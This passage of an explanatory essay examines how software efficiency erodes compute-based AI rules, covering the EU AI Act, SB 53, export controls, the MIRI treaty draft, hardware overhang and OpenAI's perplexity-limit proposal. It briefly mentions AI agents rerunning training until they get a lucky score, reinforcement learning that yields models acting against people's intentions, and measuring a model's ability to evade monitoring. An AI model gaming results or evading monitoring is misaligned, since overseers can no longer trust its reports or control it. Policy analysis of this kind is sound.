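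When hardware is fixed, unreliable reports from agents leave less computing power for other research. An agent that repeats training runs until it gets a lucky score wastes chips that could have tested other ideas, and checking its claim uses more. Prime Intellect's agents had less opportunity to do this because its rules fixed the number of runs and the random starting points in advance. A company could set similar rules for its own agents, but only for goals it can define in advance.

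The largest software gains came from a few major changes, such as the transformer and the Chinchilla balance. InnovationEval gives no sign that AI can yet produce even a much smaller advance without help. If progress depends on ideas like these, today's systems would use up the easy savings, and further gains would require people to come up with the next major idea. But the rise from 3-fold to 52-fold on Anthropic's test suggests that models are improving quickly enough that this could change soon.

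Anthropic argues that AI may not need brilliant ideas, because most progress is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that kind of work. The NanoGPT contest partly supports this, since shallow and moderate changes produced most of the speedup. But Anthropic's cycle begins with scaling something up, and a company with a fixed number of chips can do that only by training for longer, taking chips from other work or first making its software more efficient.

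## What happens to safety measures that count hardware when software improves?

Governments can count chips more easily than they can judge what a finished model might do. Only a few companies make the best chips, and a large cluster uses so much electricity that its owner can't easily hide it. Several laws and proposals therefore treat compute as a stand-in for danger. They assume that training a dangerous model takes at least a certain amount of compute, but that amount falls as people and AI systems find ways to train equally capable models with less.

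### What the rules count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then test the model for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can dispute the presumption, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to models below the threshold or change the threshold. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers followed in August 2026.

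California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later stages such as reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶. The number comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. These laws assume that models below the threshold are seldom among the most dangerous. Even if that is true when lawmakers choose the number, it may no longer be true a few years later.

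Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly according to how much arithmetic a chip can do per second. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on the H800, which NVIDIA designed to comply with the first version of the rules. The US restricted that chip too, a year after introducing those rules. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its policy by considering licences case by case for chips up to about the level of NVIDIA's H200.

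The controls are based on the assumption that a rival can't make up for missing chips with better software. This assumption is safer than the one behind a fixed threshold, because software that both countries share doesn't change the ratio of their effective compute. If one country has ten times the chips of the other and both become three times as efficient, the first still has ten times the effective compute. Software undermines the controls when the country with fewer chips has better methods, or when the danger comes from a country reaching a certain ability, whether or not it is ahead.

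The strictest proposals would cap training worldwide. MIRI researchers have drafted an international agreement, which no government has adopted. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²², but people could keep using today's AI. Inspectors would track chips, check how they are used and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

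A cap works only if nobody can build a dangerous system within it. By Carlsmith's central estimate, 10²⁴ FLOP is also roughly what a human brain performs while a person grows up. If software ever learned as efficiently as a brain, a developer could train a human-level system without breaking the agreement.

### How quickly does a threshold wear out?

If software becomes g times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold in

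t = 1 / log₁₀ g years.

At a factor of 3 a year, for example, log₁₀ 3 is 0.477, so t is 2.1 years. Published estimates of software progress cover all the rates below:

| Efficiency gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20 times (MIRI's forecast) | 9 months | 18 months |

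The higher estimated rates of software progress deserve more weight here than in the argument about human-level AI. A compute threshold fails when someone reaches an existing ability with less compute, and the estimates are highest for this kind of catch-up progress.

Biden's order set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP just over three years ago. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods of 2023 would now need about 3 × 10²⁴. If they cut it by a factor of 10 each year, the model would need less than 10²³.

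Anthropic's own figures suggest that the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is already too high. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish credited much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. He warned that a rule based only on 10²⁶ FLOP can miss capable models, and said an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had escaped regulation for this reason. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and it has recommended 10²⁵ since June.

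A participant in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that the count includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replies that the word "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more compute. Even so, outsiders had overestimated how much compute many Claude models used. Unless they overestimated the compute for older models by as much, they also underestimated how fast Anthropic's software improved.

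A cap also becomes harder to enforce as training requires less computation. Suppose an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about 32,000 chips, which fill a very large data centre. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, a developer needs only about 320 chips to get the same result in the same time, so inspectors have to find much smaller sites. The MIRI draft allows a wide margin, since 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. With a hundredfold gain, they could achieve the same result in under three weeks.

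### What can developers below a cap achieve?

These calculations assume that new methods save as much compute in small training runs as in large ones. If savings grow with scale, developers below a cap gain less. By Forethought's estimates, a tenfold fall in required compute takes 1.9 years at the growing scale of leading models, but 3.6 years at a constant small scale.

A single invention can have the same uneven effect. Suppose researchers found a successor to the transformer that saved 100-fold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and its advantage grew 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, as the transformer's did over the LSTM. At 10²⁴, it would save only

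100 / 2.6² ≈ 15-fold.

With more efficient software, a developer who stayed within a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could match an older run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but not one of 10²⁶. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accordingly concludes that efficiency gains have helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with less. But a permanent cap would encourage researchers to look for methods that work well in runs of the permitted size.

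Small developers can also use distillation to learn from larger models. A legal threshold doesn't stop this, because companies above it keep producing better models to copy. A worldwide cap would stop anyone from training stronger models to distill from, but existing ones would remain, and most were trained with well over 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Is an unreliable filter worth having?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argued that lawmakers can't choose a meaningful threshold in advance because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which came out seven months earlier. Estimated as 6 × N × D, training compute was about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and about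 7 × 10²³ for Llama, a fifth as much.

Hooker's other main objection is that developers can make a model more capable without adding much training compute. They can let it reason for longer, give it tools or train it on the outputs of a bigger model. Anyone who counts operations must also decide whether to include the compute used to train that bigger model or generate its data. She recommended thresholds that adjust automatically to the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk.

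A compute threshold that rises automatically with the largest training runs will keep covering the models most likely to have new abilities. But a model that worried regulators two years ago will fall below the threshold, even though it is no less dangerous and far more people can now afford to train one like it. A threshold meant to catch a particular danger would have to fall as software improves.

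Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler view compute thresholds more favourably in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but list practical advantages that no other measure combines. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, outsiders can check it, and a developer can't easily reduce it without getting a worse model. A threshold also spares small companies and universities, which can't afford such large runs. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to decide which models regulators should examine more closely, then using tests of what a model can do to decide which precautions its developer must take.

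Their position holds up well against Hooker's criticisms, since a first filter can be imprecise about danger as long as it lets very few dangerous models through. A threshold that most of a leading company's new models fall below doesn't meet that condition. Lowering it to 10²⁵ would help, and would burden developers little if harmless models only had to undergo some extra testing. If software keeps improving by a factor of 3 a year, lawmakers would have to make another cut of that size in about two years, and each cut would bring more small developers under the rules.

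### Who benefits first from better software?

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that gains in compute efficiency have two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. The performance effect is that everyone who adopts the new methods can train a better model with the compute they already have. The developers with the most compute therefore tend to keep their lead, discovering new abilities first while smaller developers reach them later.

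Suppose a large company has 100 times as much compute as a small one, and both use the same methods. If efficiency triples every year and neither buys more chips, the small company needs 4.2 years to match what the large one can do today. If efficiency grows tenfold every year, the small company needs two years. The large company will have moved further ahead by then, but its lead does little to reduce the danger if today's model can already help someone make a biological weapon. Anson Ho of Epoch AI describes this case, in which novices can train such models themselves soon after the leading models become good enough to help them make a weapon.

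Pilz and his co-authors see the delay as time to prepare. If the largest developers have to report dangerous abilities as soon as they find them, governments can strengthen defences before those abilities spread. Even as thresholds become less effective, governments can then still use them to identify the companies most likely to see a danger first. The plan depends on the delay being long enough, and theft, published research and distillation can all shorten it.

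The lead may also matter less in some activities than in others. If two companies compete at finding and fixing software flaws, the one with the better model keeps an advantage however good both become. But having a better model doesn't let a defender stop an attack that needs only a fixed level of skill and has no good countermeasure.

### Limits on research itself

Better methods erode any fixed cap, so the MIRI draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. If the cap stays at 10²⁴ FLOP while efficiency triples every year, developers gain as much effective compute in ten years as if the cap had risen almost 60,000-fold. The draft relies on legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification.

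Enforcing such a ban would be much harder than counting chips. A researcher can write a training method on a page, and many methods can be tested with little compute. Contestants in the NanoGPT race made their models train 31 times faster on eight GPUs, half the number at which the MIRI draft would start monitoring a cluster. Inspectors would also struggle to decide which projects to forbid, since a technique that saves compute might also help a hospital run a diagnostic model or a safety researcher study one. But if the most important methods prove useful only in large runs, as Josephson argues, a cap on experiments would slow much of the dangerous research without anyone having to police the methods themselves.

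The other difficulty is that outside researchers check companies' claims partly by reading and repeating published work, and secrecy would leave that knowledge with a few companies and governments. A ban on publishing might also be illegal in some countries. In 1996, a US district court ruled in a case about encryption software that source code is protected speech.

Some plans try to avoid the conflict by monitoring hardware so closely that algorithms can stay public. *backslashN's Shortform* describes one, Plan A, which relies on inspectors watching every cluster large enough to use the published methods dangerously. backslashN worries that Anthropic's figures undermine the plan, because if frontier models take less than 10²⁶ FLOP, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to do this. The concern is reasonable, but the plan could still work for a while if inspectors also monitored smaller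 clusters.

### Hardware overhang

A limit on training could also make later progress more sudden. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg set out the underlying idea in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). If hardware is the last obstacle to human-level AI, the first such system will probably need one of the world's most powerful computers. Its owner can therefore run only a few copies, which gives others time to react. If software is the last obstacle, chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful while researchers look for the missing method, and whoever finds it can run a very large number of copies almost at once. Later writers call this unused computing capacity a hardware overhang.

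A cap on training runs might lead to a sudden jump in the effective compute they use. Suppose governments freeze the size of training runs for five years but let companies keep buying chips to run existing models. If the capacity of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, it rises 98-fold over the freeze (2.5⁵). If researchers also make software three times as efficient each year, effective compute rises another 243-fold (3⁵), or about 24,000-fold in total. When the freeze ends, or someone breaks it, a company could use much of that increase in its next training run instead of spreading it over several.

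The main counterargument is that this reasoning assumes the cap wouldn't affect the growth of chips and software. Investors buy chips partly because they expect each generation of models to be better than the last, so a long freeze would probably reduce spending. Software would also improve more slowly if finding the best methods requires large experiments. Even if AI caught up suddenly after the freeze, it would reach a given level of ability no earlier than it would have without the freeze, and the world would have had five more years to prepare.

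Developers also leave less hardware unused today than Shulman and Sandberg's example suggests. They already train and run models on as many chips as they can get, and have released a long series of increasingly capable systems. The number of copies is still a serious concern, since OpenAI might already have enough chips to run the 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues estimated. Capping single training runs would not reduce that number, but limiting the total stock of chips, or what companies may use them for, would reduce both the number of copies and the overhang.

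### Limits based on ability

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested measuring the model instead of the hardware. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the same kind of quantity as the error L in the Chinchilla formula. Companies would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

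A limit on perplexity doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient, because more compute and better algorithms both lower perplexity. For that reason, a METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

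OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea a week later. They proposed that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability loosen only as safeguards improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Companies would first have to agree on how to measure perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their error per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500. Their errors per token are 1.00 and 0.67, so only the second appears to have fallen below Pachocki's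 0.68. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would fix this, as long as everyone tested on the same text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised more basic problems in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own trend, but objected that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training and misses reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures behind this objection, which use Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

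| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart. If Anthropic's index uses a similar scale, developers would have needed about 30 to 100 times as much training compute to gain that much from compute alone, at 11 to 15 points for each tenfold increase. This is strong evidence that perplexity can't be the only measure. A count of operations at least includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, although it misses gains in efficiency.

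Kaplan's two other objections are about how companies would respond. A developer could change its training so that the model scored worse on perplexity but was just as capable (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). Companies might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

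In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that algorithmic advances would keep accumulating behind any limit on finished models, and that a rival who stole those advances could end the arrangement. He would rather cap compute. But a cap on compute also has to keep falling as methods improve, unless it is tight enough to slow the research.

Kaplan would keep perplexity and add three measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results, since outsiders can't test unreleased models. The third measure addresses self-improving software most directly, but it is hard to define, as the companies' uncertain productivity figures show.

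Anthropic also limits the feedback loop itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Because the delay is fixed, it slows the loop proportionally more when progress is faster. If each generation takes three months, the wait adds about 15% to the cycle. If AI shortened the cycle to 33 days, the same wait would add more than 40%.
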